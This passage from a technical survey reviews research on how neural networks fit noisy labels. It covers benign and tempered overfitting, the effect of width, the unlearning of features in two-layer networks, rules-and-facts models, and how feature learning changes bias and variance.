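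In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the analysis of random networks to ReLU neurons and weights that take any value in a bounded range. They let an adversary corrupt a share p of the labels after seeing the inputs. In the proof, they fit the corrupted labels with a small network that adds a narrow spike at each one, then show that many larger networks compute nearly the same function.

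For deep enough networks, the chance of a wrong prediction is at most of order mp, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width. This bound has the tempered form because it stays constant as n grows, but the factor m makes it weak. With 10% corrupted labels (p = 0.1), it exceeds 100% for any width above ten, even without the hidden constants. The theorem also has no matching lower bound, so it does not exclude benign overfitting.

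### Whether wider networks suffer less

The formula for an infinitely wide network does not depend on width. Near the interpolation threshold, noise should harm a finite network more than the formula predicts, and this extra harm should shrink as the network widens.

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, found that wider networks lost less accuracy when they fit noisy labels. They flipped 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained 16-layer Wide Residual Networks, with width factors from 1 to 4, for 200 epochs. Accuracy at the end of training rose with width, with the largest gains among the narrow networks. Accuracy at the best epoch hardly changed, so width made little difference to how well the networks learned the signal.

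To explain this, Wen and colleagues analysed a linear classifier on two Gaussian clusters, with r times as many parameters as examples. If a share p of the labels is wrong and r stays fixed as the number of examples grows, training converges to a classifier whose clean error stays above a positive constant. This constant shrinks as r/p rises, much like the bound of Karhadkar and colleagues, which depends on the ratio of dimension to wrong labels. Stopping training early brings the clean error to zero.

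The analogy with width is loose. A linear classifier has as many parameters as input dimensions, so raising r changes the data, whereas widening a residual network does not. Wen and colleagues say the relation between the two is unclear.

Wen and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, and the validation loss rose as the network fitted more of the training set. A smaller residual network interpolated unaltered CIFAR-10 without a similar decline in validation performance. They attribute the difference to mislabelled images in ImageNet. They use "benign" more loosely than Mallinar and colleagues do in their taxonomy, to mean only that validation performance does not fall as training continues.

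Kornowski and colleagues found that width had almost no effect. Networks of 50 and 3,000 neurons trained on 500 examples had nearly the same noise profiles at each of three input dimensions between 250 and 10,000. This need not contradict the CIFAR-10 result, because both networks were probably far beyond the interpolation threshold. Even in 250 dimensions, 50 neurons have about 12,500 first-layer weights, or 25 for each example.

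In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, gave a fraction of those pairs random wrong answers, and varied the width from 17 to 4,097 neurons. Near the interpolation threshold, test accuracy fell as width increased. Beyond it, wider ReLU networks did better, while networks with some other activation functions stopped improving. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger widths.

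Learning to add is a useful test of the strong claim because a fixed kernel is of little help. At infinite width, the network's tangent kernel depends only on whether two pairs of numbers share their first number, their second number, both or neither. It would treat the addition table the same way if the rows and columns were shuffled, so it cannot use the regularity that makes new sums predictable. Wider networks that learn to add from noisy examples must therefore be using something other than this fixed kernel.

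Trained networks can also learn the rule from noisy data and still have a large error on clean test data. In a network trained with 80% of the answers wrong, Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, and the reduced network answered new sums almost perfectly.

### Language-model architectures on noisy reasoning tasks

The largest departure from slope one comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions that combine two facts about invented people. The addition models had four layers and learned from 40,000 sums. In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong, and every digit of each wrong sum was incorrect.

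By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers in their training data and still had near-perfect accuracy on new questions. Results were similar with 2% and 10% wrong answers. At 10%, a profile of slope one would have meant that the models got about one new question in ten wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture would predict the same error rate, because the models can clearly learn to recognise which answer is correct.

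The order of events resembles that in Mallinar and colleagues' regression experiment. For about the first 4,000 steps, the addition models learned the rule and correctly answered even the corrupted training sums. After about step 5,000 they began to memorise the wrong answers, but unlike the regression network, they got hardly any worse on new questions while doing so.

These results show near-benign overfitting at one sample size, but they don't establish a limit as n grows. Du and colleagues scored only the first part of each answer, which for addition is the leading digit. They also expect accuracy on new questions to collapse eventually as the share of wrong answers rises. Even so, fitting noise harmed these models far less than it harmed the image classifiers, which suggests that the slope depends on the task and the architecture as well as on interpolation.

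## Whether learned features survive the fitting of noise

A kernel method's features stay fixed while it memorises wrong labels. A network's features can change as it memorises, so it may lose a representation it learned earlier, which researchers call feature unlearning. Fitting noise would then remove the network's advantage over a kernel, as well as adding error around the mislabelled points. The small transformers that memorised wrong sums kept the rule of addition, but the most detailed theory of this question predicts that a two-layer network loses what it has learned.

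### Why fitting noise takes large output weights

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) develops the theory for a one-hidden-layer network under the mean-field scaling, where the output is the average of a_j σ(w_j·x) over m neurons. Every hidden weight vector w_j has length one, and all the output weights a_j start at the same value. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a single-index model, g(w*·x), plus noise of variance σ². Gradient descent in very small steps minimises the squared error on n examples. As the network widens, the ratio of examples to first-layer weights, α = n/(md), stays constant and below one, so the network has enough weights to fit every training label exactly.

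A short argument shows what interpolation demands of the output weights. If the network fits every label, its outputs contain the noise, so the average of ε_i f(x_i) over the training set is about σ². A single neuron has only d weights to adjust, and even its best direction gives a correlation with the noise of at most about Cσ√(d/n), where C depends on the activation function. The network averages its neurons with weights a_j, and therefore

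$$\sigma^2 \le \text{mean}|a_j|\cdot C\sigma\sqrt{d/n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{mean}|a_j| \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd} = \frac{\sigma}{C}\sqrt{\alpha m}.$$

The output weights thus have to grow from order one to order √m, which turns the prefactor 1/m into 1/√m, the NTK scaling. So a network that starts in the feature-learning regime can fit the noise in its data only by moving to the scale at which networks train lazily.

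### Learning, plateau, unlearning

Montanari and Urbani scale time so that features form at a time of order one, whatever the width. During this early period the neurons turn towards w*, and training and test error fall together. If the target function g equals the activation function, both errors approach the Bayes risk.

A long plateau follows, during which the test error hardly changes while the training error slowly falls and the output weights slowly grow. This growth comes from corrections of size 1/m to the mean-field equations. Their effect accumulates in proportion to t/m, so it becomes significant when t is of order m.

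From then on the network overfits. The output weights grow to γ√m, where γ is close to the smallest value that permits interpolation, and the training error goes to zero. The alignment of each neuron with the hidden direction, w_j·w*, falls to order 1/√m, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data. Throughout training, everything else adjusts much faster than the output weights, so at any moment the errors are close to those of a network with output weights frozen at their current size.

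In the limit of large width, the final test error is approximately

$$R_{\text{end}} \approx \sigma^2 + \|g_{\text{nl}}\|^2 + \gamma^2\,\|\sigma_{\text{nl}}\|^2 ,$$

where g_nl and σ_nl are what remains of the target and of the activation function after one subtracts the best linear fit, and ‖·‖² is the average square. In one of the cases they simulated, σ² is 0.09 and both nonlinear parts have an average square of 1/6. Since γ² is at most about 0.26 there, the test error ends between 0.26 and 0.30. The network had come close to 0.09 before it overfitted. Most of the increase, 0.17, is the nonlinear part of the target, which the network had learned and then lost. The random function that it uses to store the noise adds at most 0.04.

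A network whose output weights start at order √m never learns the nonlinear part. Within a time of order 1/m it matches the best linear predictor, and its test error then stops changing. Its hidden weights later move far, but at right angles to w*, so here too large weight changes produce no useful features.

At a constant α, wider networks begin to overfit later, and the best time to stop training is the end of the early period. Deep image classifiers also do better when training stops early, but their later decline could come from memorized noise alone, so it is not evidence that they unlearn features.

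### How much of this is proved

Montanari and Urbani proved only the early part of this account for the actual network. No output weight can grow faster than linearly in time, which gives

$$\text{test error}-\text{training error} \ \le\ C\,\frac{(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt m}$$

for constants a₀, a₁ and C, when the activation function is smooth enough and bounded. The gap is therefore small as long as t grows more slowly than m^(1/4). They also proved that the network follows the mean-field equations up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). With 10,000 neurons and constants ignored, these times are 10 and about 2, whereas the predicted onset of overfitting is of order 10,000. The theorems show that overfitting can't come early. They do not show that it comes at a time of order m or that it destroys the features.

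The rest relies on an approximation from statistical physics. Each example's fitting error is a random function of the weights, because the example is random. Montanari and Urbani replaced these functions with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance, let n and d go to infinity, and obtained a closed set of equations for the output weights, the alignment and the overlaps between neurons. They solved the equations numerically and also used expansions for large m. The drop in alignment to order 1/√m comes from the numerical solutions, which they say were not precise enough to determine how long the overfitting period lasts.

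They also trained two-layer networks with stochastic gradient descent in 200 dimensions, with α = 0.3. The output weights and the training and test errors matched the equations well. When the labels were pure noise, the curves of a/√m against t/m for different widths roughly coincided, as the theory predicts. Their published alignment curves for the late period come from solving the equations rather than from the trained networks, so the networks' main evidence for unlearning is the rise in test error.

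### Unlearning without memorisation

A network can also lose its features without fitting noise. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, used nearly the same network and target but drew a fresh batch of examples at every step, so no example was repeated and the network had nothing to memorise.

Their result is easiest to follow if one expands the activation function and the target in Hermite polynomials, H₁(z) = z, H₂(z) = z² − 1, H₃(z) = z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. Let c_k be the coefficients of the activation function and g_k those of the target. In the limit of infinite width, all neurons share one alignment R with the hidden direction and one output weight a. The parts of the neurons that point elsewhere average out, and the test error becomes

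$$\sigma^2 + \sum_{k\ge1} k!\,\big(g_k - a\,c_k R^k\big)^2 .$$

The noise variance σ² is only a constant here. It has no effect on how R and a change.

Training first raises R quickly while a stays near its starting value, and then both drift slowly. Any pair of values with aR = g₁/c₁ fits the linear part of the target. If this product stays constant, the network's k-th coefficient is proportional to R^(k−1), so decreasing R and increasing a shrinks every nonlinear term. When those terms increase the loss, gradient descent moves in that direction. R then tends to zero, a tends to infinity, and the network ends up computing a linear function.

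For example, when the activation function is z + (z² − 1) and the target is z − (z² − 1), the test error at aR = 1 is σ² + 2(1 + R)², which falls as R approaches zero. A network with output weight −1 and neurons pointing away from w* would match this target exactly, but all the output weights start positive, and training never reaches it.

Imai and colleagues give two conditions for unlearning. Counting only degrees of two or more, let k₁ be the lowest degree that occurs in the activation function, and k₀ the lowest that occurs in both the activation function and the target. At small R, the unwanted nonlinearity adds an error of order R^(2k₁−2). The shared term of degree k₀ changes the error by order R^(k₀−1), lowering it if the term's coefficients in the activation function and the target have the same sign and raising it if they have opposite signs. The term with the lower power of R dominates.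 Unlearning therefore happens if k₀ + 1 > 2k₁, as when the activation function has a quadratic term and the target has neither a quadratic nor a cubic one. It also happens if k₀ + 1 < 2k₁ and the shared coefficients have opposite signs. In both cases, the starting value of a must also be large enough to put the network on the branch that leads to R = 0.

Alignment decays slowly. With a quadratic term of the wrong sign, R falls like the inverse cube root of the training time, so it halves when the training time grows eightfold. In simulations of real networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons, in 10,000 dimensions with 10,000 fresh examples per step, alignment gradually decayed and output weights grew over 10,000 steps. The theorem assumes that R moves much faster than a. Imai and colleagues checked this numerically but proved it only for small R.

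The two causes affect the test error differently and have different remedies. The test error rises when a network memorises, whereas during unlearning on fresh data it keeps falling, though only to the level of a lazy network. In Montanari and Urbani's matched example, the activation function and the target share all their coefficients, so neither condition of Imai and colleagues holds, and training on fresh data would take the network to the Bayes risk. The network there loses its features because it reuses a finite set of noisy examples. Stopping before a time of order m prevents this, and so should any penalty that holds the average output weight well below √m, because such a network cannot interpolate. With fresh data, it helps to use an activation function whose lowest nonlinear term agrees in sign with the target's, or to start with small output weights.

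### A rule underneath memorised answers

In contrast, Liu and Lu's modular-addition experiments suggest that learned features can survive the fitting of noise, since filtering recovered the rule from networks trained on data in which 80% of the answers were wrong.

Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights, one for the first number a, one for the second number b, and one for the possible answers c. For a network with the squared activation function, theorists know a solution that adds perfectly on clean data. Within each neuron, all three lists are cosine waves of the same frequency ω, and the phase of the answer wave is the sum of the phases of the two input waves. Squaring the sum of the input waves produces a wave in a + b, because a product of two cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles. Multiplying by the answer wave and adding up neurons with different phases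 leaves terms of the form

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega}{113}\,(a+b-c)\Big).$$

Every such term is largest when c is the correct answer, and over several frequencies only the correct answer collects all the maxima.

No one has an exact solution for ReLU networks, so Liu and Lu tested whether theirs had come close to this one. For every neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the answer weights and kept only that frequency in all three lists. The removed frequencies could still reproduce many of the wrong training answers but had little ability to add. The phases of the remaining waves also followed the rule for the known solution. Liu and Lu also replaced the ReLU with a square after training. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, and recall of the wrong answers dropped.

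The rule is learnable at 80% noise because the noise is spread over the 112 wrong answers to a sum, each with a probability of about 0.7%, while the right answer has 20%.

Liu and Lu then tried to separate the rule from the noise without using knowledge of addition, by ranking whole neurons and deleting the less important ones. This helped much less than filtering, and it helped most when there was little noise. Evidently the same neurons both compute the rule and fit the noise. So the features survived, but the network answered new sums poorly under heavy noise, and only someone who already knew the form of the rule could extract it.

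### Rules and facts

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies whether a single predictor can apply a rule and also recall its exceptions. In the model, most training labels follow a linear rule, sign(w*·x), but a share q are "facts", with labels drawn at random. In training, the facts act as label noise that makes a share q/2 of all labels wrong. The model differs from ordinary label noise in its scoring, which counts errors in recalling the facts as well as errors on new inputs.

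For Gaussian inputs, with n proportional to d, two numbers describe everything that matters about a kernel K(u) that depends on the cosine u between inputs:

$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0),\qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1)-K(0)-K'(0).$$

Two different inputs are nearly orthogonal, so their similarity is almost linear in u, with slope μ₁². The similarity of an input to itself exceeds that line by μ⋆². This excess acts as a built-in ridge, as it does in the spiky kernels of Haas and colleagues. Here the ridge has size μ⋆²/μ₁² and is added to a linear regression, but the predictor still fits every label.

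For squared error, Farné and colleagues calculated the best total ridge for learning the rule. Relative to μ₁², it is

$$\frac{\pi}{2(1-q)^2}-1 ,$$

which does not depend on the sample size. With 10% facts this is 0.94. The built-in ridge of the random-feature kernel with ReLU activation is 0.36, and that of the kernel with the smooth, S-shaped erf activation is 0.09. Both need an additional ridge to learn the rule as well as possible, and then they forget some of the facts. A kernel whose built-in ridge is exactly 0.94 needs no additional ridge. It recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel regression can. With about 2.2 examples per dimension, its error on new inputs is 20.8%, against 20.1% for the best possible method.

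As n/d grows, the error of kernel regression falls like √(d/n), with the same leading constant for every ridge and every nonlinear kernel. In this model, memorising the facts therefore doesn't change the leading-order error when n/d is large, although the best possible error falls faster, like d/n. The rule is linear, so a fixed kernel already has the features needed to learn it. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that trains its first layer could reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

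They then tested photographs from CIFAR-10, using cats and dogs for the rule and automobiles with random labels for the facts. For Gaussian kernels trained on 12,288 images, the width with the lowest test error differed between fitting without a ridge and fitting with a tuned ridge, so no single width was best in both cases. Kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ also performed differently on these images, so these two numbers do not fully determine a kernel's performance outside the Gaussian model.

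The comparison with learned features used 6,144 images, 1,228 of them automobiles. Farné and colleagues trained a wide two-layer convolutional network and a four-layer one with about as many parameters, on squared error and without weight decay. They froze the hidden layers, discarded the output layer and refitted it to the same labels with every strength of ridge. They did the same with the two-layer network's random initial features. The table gives the outcome:

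| Hidden features | Output layer without a ridge | Output layer with the lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random, two layers | recalls the facts | forgets a substantial share of them |
| Learned, two layers | lower test error than random features | recalls more facts than random features, but not all |
| Learned, four layers | much lower test error, recalls every fact | still recalls every fact |

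With the four-layer features, fitting the noise required no trade-off. A deeper residual network showed the same tendency, as did networks with all layers trained, across different amounts of weight decay.

The design makes it easier for rules and facts to coexist than it would be with ordinary label noise. The facts are all automobiles and the test images are all cats and dogs, so a network can store the random labels in a region that no test image reaches. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, wrong labels on cats harmed predictions for cats and hardly any others. This suggests that random labels on automobiles would do little damage here, even to a network that isn't especially good at separating rules from facts. Random labels on some of the cats and dogs would be a harder test.

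### Hidden layers trained on noisy labels

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared whole representations. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in representation A and measured how near the same two images are in representation B. The resulting score is 0 if A predicts the neighbourhoods of B perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits and convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10, with and without wrong labels.

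In very wide networks, the hidden layers learned from clean labels and those learned from noisy labels predicted each other almost perfectly. The damage appeared just before the output, where the last hidden layer predicted the ten output values well with clean labels but much worse with noisy ones. The loss of information grew with the share of wrong labels.

The agreement appears to be strong evidence that features survive, but it may instead mean that these networks learned few features for the noise to damage. On the digits, the hidden layers of very wide networks trained on clean labels also became equivalent to random features. Two networks that both stay close to their random starting point will resemble each other whatever their labels were. Umar and colleagues did not report this comparison for the convolutional networks.

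Memorising purely random labels can make a network's features worse than no training at all. Umar and colleagues fitted a classifier for the true digits on features learned from random labels, and it was less accurate than one fitted on random features, though the gap narrowed in wider networks.

*Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) followed fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels for up to a million passes over the data. For about the first 100 passes, the largest network, which had seven layers, learned only the correctly labelled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. After about 7,000 passes the test loss fell again, although the network had fitted the wrong labels well.

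Meanwhile, the average activation of mislabelled images diverged from that of correctly labelled images of the same class, most of all in the layers near the output. Correctly classified test images stayed close to the correctly labelled training images. This separation can't fully explain the late improvement, because a five-layer network separated the two groups about as well and its test loss did not recover. Kubo and colleagues call the final state benign, but a test loss that falls after a rise may still be far from the best achievable.

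The order of learning also varies between experiments. Kubo and colleagues saw correct labels learned first, as in the transformers that learned addition. Liu and Lu saw networks fit wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones in the earliest passes, on modular addition and handwritten digits. They attribute this to training on the full data set at every step, where a wrong label can change the network more than a correct one.

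### Where the settings differ

The experiments and theories differ in several respects at once.

| Work | Loss | Weight decay | Network | Training | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Urbani | squared error | none | two layers, 1/m scaling, 3.3 first-layer weights per example | past a time of order m | lost |
| Imai and colleagues | squared error | none | two layers, 1/m scaling | fresh data at every step | lost under the stated conditions |
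| Liu and Lu | cross-entropy | 0.1 | two layers, up to about 218 weights per example | 200,000 passes | kept, but masked |
| Farné and colleagues | squared error | none in the main test | two or four layers, convolutional | one run, then a refitted output layer | kept with four layers |
| Kubo and colleagues | cross-entropy | none | seven layers, about 288 weights per example | 100,000 passes | noisy and clean images separate |

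The loss alone does not explain the split, because the four-layer network of Farné and colleagues kept its features under squared error. Weight decay probably helped on modular addition by holding down the output weights that noise would otherwise inflate, but Farné and colleagues got their main result without it. Too little training is not a sufficient explanation for the intact features either. In the theory of Montanari and Urbani, a network loses its alignment while it fits the noise, so it should already have lost its features by the time it has fitted every wrong label.

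The number of examples per input dimension, n/d, may matter more. The bound derived above requires the average output weight to reach about √(n/d), ignoring a constant and the size of the noise. In the theory, n/d grows with the width, so the output weights must grow without limit. In the cat-and-dog experiment, n/d is only 2, so the output weights would hardly need to grow. The bound applies to fully connected networks, so it is only a rough guide for a convolutional network. It also doesn't account for modular addition, where n/d is 28 (6,384 examples with 226 input coordinates).

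The identical starting weights may also explain the loss of the hidden direction. In the equations of Montanari and Urbani, every neuron has the same output weight and the same alignment at all times, so the neurons cannot take on different roles, and all of them lose the hidden direction together. In networks with random output weights and many spare neurons, different neurons can learn different frequencies, as on modular addition. With spare capacity, the XOR networks described earlier even improved their features after they had fitted the wrong labels.

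A deep network can also store noise in its later layers and leave the earlier ones unchanged. The separation that Kubo and colleagues found near the output fits this idea. So does the difference between the two-layer and four-layer networks of Farné and colleagues, though they caution that depth may not be the only cause.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as losing a feature. Montanari and Urbani track the alignment of a single neuron, which falls to order 1/√m. By then the output weights have grown to order √m, so their product with the alignment is still of order one, and the network still computes the linear part of the target along w*. The hidden direction is still in the weights, spread thinly over all the neurons, much as the addition rule was in the networks of Liu and Lu. Those networks also gave poor answers until someone filtered them. The feature may therefore be masked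 rather than erased, but Montanari and Urbani did not try to recover the direction from an interpolating network.

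## How feature learning changes bias and variance

Fitting noisy labels can raise a network's test error by increasing its bias or its variance. In kernel theory, the increase in error comes entirely from variance. In Montanari and Urbani's theory of feature unlearning, it comes mostly from bias, because every network loses the same nonlinear part of the target. Researchers cannot distinguish these accounts from total test error alone, so they have measured bias and variance separately and tried to trace the variance to its causes.

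### Three sources of variance

Three things change when someone repeats a training run from scratch: the training inputs, the noise in their labels, and the network's random initial weights. If training does not change the kernel, the prediction at x is a(x)·(f*_n + ε), where the weights a(x) depend on the inputs and, in a network of finite width, on the initial weights. Let ā(x) be the average of a(x) over initial weights. The label noise then adds a variance of

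$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|a\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\bar a\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|a-\bar a\|^2 .$$

Ensembling, which means averaging the outputs of many networks trained on the same data from different initial weights, removes the last term but leaves the one before it. Averaging over many training sets instead is called bagging.

The last term is an interaction, meaning that it arises only when two sources of randomness are both present. Interactions make it ambiguous how much each source contributes. Suppose a prediction is off by u·v, where the training sample determines u, the initial weights determine v, and u and v are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. The error then has variance one. Averaging over training samples removes all of this variance, and so does averaging over initial weights, so all of it could be attributed to either source.

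One way to divide the variance is to put its sources in order and give the first all the variance that involves it. *What causes the test error?* (2020) analyses a two-layer network using the order label noise, then sample, then initialisation, and notes that d'Ascoli and colleagues had used label noise, then initialisation, then sample in the same year. The two orders can divide the same total differently. An analysis of variance instead gives each source and each combination of sources its own term, which makes seven terms for three sources.

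A kernel that has learned from the labels complicates this further. Its weights a_y(x) depend on the noise, so averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[a_y]\cdot f^*_n + \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[a_y\cdot\varepsilon].$$

With a fixed kernel, the first term equals the prediction from clean labels and the second term is zero. Neither has to be true when the kernel is learned, so label noise can shift the average predictor. Part of the error it adds is then bias, and the amount can depend on the target.

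### The peak at the interpolation threshold

In the textbook view, larger models have lower bias and higher variance, so test error traces a U as the model grows. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat wrote in 1992 that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance", and believed neural networks followed this rule. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) proposed a different curve, double descent, in which test error follows the U up to the interpolation threshold, peaks there, and then falls again as the model grows further.

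Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) sometimes had to add wrong labels before the peak appeared in modern architectures. In the simplest model, though, label noise does not cause the peak.

In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) studied regression on random features, where the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights and only the output weights are fitted to data. They calculated every term of the decomposition exactly. The bias falls steadily as the model grows, but the variance diverges at the interpolation threshold because of the interaction between the sample and the initial weights. Label noise can make this peak in variance worse, but the peak exists without it.

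The divergence at p = n comes from the table of feature values, which has one row for each of the n examples and one column for each of the p features. At p = n the table is square, and a random square table is usually close to singular. Fitting the labels exactly then requires very large output weights along one direction, which depends on both the examples and the features. These weights amplify any part of the target that the features cannot represent, just as they amplify label noise. When p is much larger than n, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the smallest of them is moderate in size. Because the divergence comes from the interaction between examples and features, ensembling and bagging each remove it.

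These results hold for fixed features. Huang and Deng liken the interpolation threshold in deep learning to a phase transition, marked by a diverging variance, but training the features could change the peak's height and location.

### What happens as trained networks get wider

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) re-examined the 1992 experiments and found that the published curves did not support the claim about networks. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on images of digits, house numbers and everyday objects, on a set of only 100 digits, and on a noisy sine curve. They used no weight decay, and training generally continued long after the networks classified every training example correctly. Both bias and variance fell as the networks widened.

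To separate the sources of variance, Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each width, ten on each of ten training sets. The variance between networks trained on the same set, which comes from the initial weights and other randomness in the optimisation, fell with width once the networks had more than enough weights to fit the data. The variance between training sets, measured on the average prediction of the ten networks trained on each set, rose slowly with width and then levelled off. They also plotted 100 functions fitted to the sine curve, with 80 training examples, at widths of 15, 1,000 and 10,000. The functions became more alike as width increased.

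In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that variance first rises and then falls as width increases, and noted the same shape in the curves of Neal and colleagues. Their main experiment used a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, at widths from one-eighth to four times the standard. They split the training images in half and trained a network on each half. Half the squared distance between the two outputs is an unbiased estimate of the variance, and subtracting it from the test error leaves the bias. The bias fell steadily with width and was much larger than the variance, so the total error also fell steadily.

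Yang and colleagues then replaced a share of the training labels with random classes. The variance grew until its rise was larger than the fall in bias, and double descent appeared. This explains why the test error peaks in some experiments and not in others. The variance nearly always has a hump, but the hump produces a peak in the test error only if the variance is large enough compared with the bias.

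Earlier theory had found a peak in the bias as well, because it used a different definition of bias. Those calculations held the training inputs fixed and averaged only over the label noise, so any variation from one set of inputs to another counted as bias. Yang and colleagues averaged over the inputs too, which moves that variation into the variance.

They also solved a small model that isolates one source. A linear network has p hidden neurons with random, untrained weights, the target is linear in d inputs, and there is far more data than dimensions. With almost no ridge and a target of unit size, their formulas reduce to

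$$\text{bias}=\Big(1-\frac pd\Big)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac pd\Big(1-\frac pd\Big)\qquad (p\le d).$$

The variance peaks at p = d/2. Because data are unlimited, all of it comes from the random first layer. Each network can represent only the part of the target that lies in the span of its p random directions, so different networks miss different parts. If the first layer could be trained, one neuron pointing along the target would be enough, so in this model feature learning would remove both bias and variance.

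Neither group of experimenters controlled how much the features changed. Widening a network at a constant output scale tends to make its training lazier, so their curves mix the effects of size and feature learning. Yang and colleagues also did not separate the sources of variance, so their label-noise experiment doesn't show how much of the added variance an ensemble would remove.

### Initial weights in lazy and feature-learning networks

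In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022), Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues varied feature learning directly, through the output scale s. Their inputs lay on a sphere in ten dimensions. The target was a polynomial of degree one to four in a single hidden direction, and the labels had no noise. For each setting they drew 20 training sets and 20 sets of initial weights and trained a ReLU network on every pair, or 400 networks per setting, aiming for a training error of 10⁻⁶.

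Lazy networks of finite width always did worse than the infinite-width kernel. Averaging 20 of them closed most of the gap, so most of it is variance from the initial weights. Feature-learning networks beat the kernel over an intermediate range of sample sizes. With enough data they also fell behind it, and from then on averaging helped them too.

Atanasov and colleagues mark the onset of this regime as the sample size n at which initialisation variance makes up half of the test error. In their task, the onset grew like √m, where m is the width. The infinite-width kernel's error falls like 1/n², while random differences between finite networks' kernels add a variance of order 1/m that more data does not remove. The two are equal at n ≈ √m, which is about 32 examples for 1,000 neurons if one ignores constants. For a harder task whose error falls like n^(−β), the same reasoning puts the onset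 at m^(1/β), which would be a million examples for the same width if β = 1/2. The constants can matter a lot, though, since Lee's fully connected networks already gained from averaging on CIFAR-10, with at most 50,000 training images.

Feature learning delayed the point at which the error flattened out and lowered the error there. At every sample size, networks with a smaller output scale had less initialisation variance. Among Wide Residual Networks that sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, the feature-learning networks similarly had lower error, and the lazy ones gained more from averaging.

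In the full decomposition for the polynomial tasks, most of the variance comes from the initial weights, especially with lazy training and many examples. Bagging barely helped, as one would expect with clean labels and a simple target, because two large training sets then contain nearly the same information.

The benefit of averaging several networks also depends on whether one averages their outputs or their kernels. Atanasov and colleagues confirmed, at several widths and output scales, that regression with a network's final tangent kernel has the same error as the network itself. They could therefore average the final kernels of many networks and fit the data once with the result. For lazy networks, this gave a clearly lower error than averaging the outputs. Regression inverts the kernel's matrix of similarities, and averaging matrices before inverting them gives a different result from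 averaging their inverses, so random differences between kernels leave an error that averaging the outputs can't remove. For feature-learning networks, the two methods did about equally well.

They suggest an explanation for the lower variance that matters for noisy labels. When the initial weights are small, the random part of the kernel is small too. Early in training, the kernel gains a component proportional to yyᵀ, the matrix of pairwise products of the training labels. It then changes mainly in scale while the network fits the data. The same labels shape every network's kernel, so networks with different initial weights end up with similar kernels.

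If the labels are noisy, however, y = f*_n + ε, and

$$yy^\top = f^*_nf_n^{*\top} + f^*_n\varepsilon^\top + \varepsilon f_n^{*\top} + \varepsilon\varepsilon^\top .$$

Three of the four terms change with every draw of the noise, so the mechanism that makes a network less sensitive to its initial weights could make it more sensitive to noise in the labels. Ensembling would not help, because all the networks in an ensemble share the same labels. The experiments used clean labels, so they could not detect this effect.

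### One gradient step in a deep linear network

The effect of noise on a learned kernel can be worked out completely in one model. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) take a network with many layers and no activation functions, under the mean-field scaling and in the limit of infinite width. They train it for one gradient step, then fit kernel regression with the features of one of its layers. They use the same noisy labels for the gradient step and the regression, whereas Ba and colleagues fitted the output weights on fresh data.

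Before the step, every layer's kernel is simply K = XᵀX/d, the table of inner products of the training inputs divided by the dimension. After it, the kernel of layer ℓ is

$$K' = K + c\,K y y^\top K,\qquad c=\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\,\big(1^2+2^2+\dots+\ell^2\big),$$

where η is the learning rate. The new term has rank one, and it strengthens the input direction Σ y_i x_i, the one most correlated with the labels. The sum of squares makes the change much larger in deep layers: at layer 10 it is 385 times the change at layer 1.

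Without a ridge, this change has no effect on the predictions. Let k(x) list the original similarities between a new input and the training inputs, and let k′(x) list the new ones. Both the table and the list change by the same factor M:

$$K' = KM,\qquad k'(x)^\top = k(x)^\top M,\qquad M = I + c\,yy^\top K,$$

$$k'(x)^\top K'^{-1}y \;=\; k(x)^\top M\,M^{-1}K^{-1}y \;=\; k(x)^\top K^{-1}y .$$

Geometrically, many linear functions fit all the labels here because there are more dimensions than examples. They agree on the span of the training inputs and differ only outside it. The gradient step strengthens a direction inside that span, so it doesn't affect which of these functions the regression selects.

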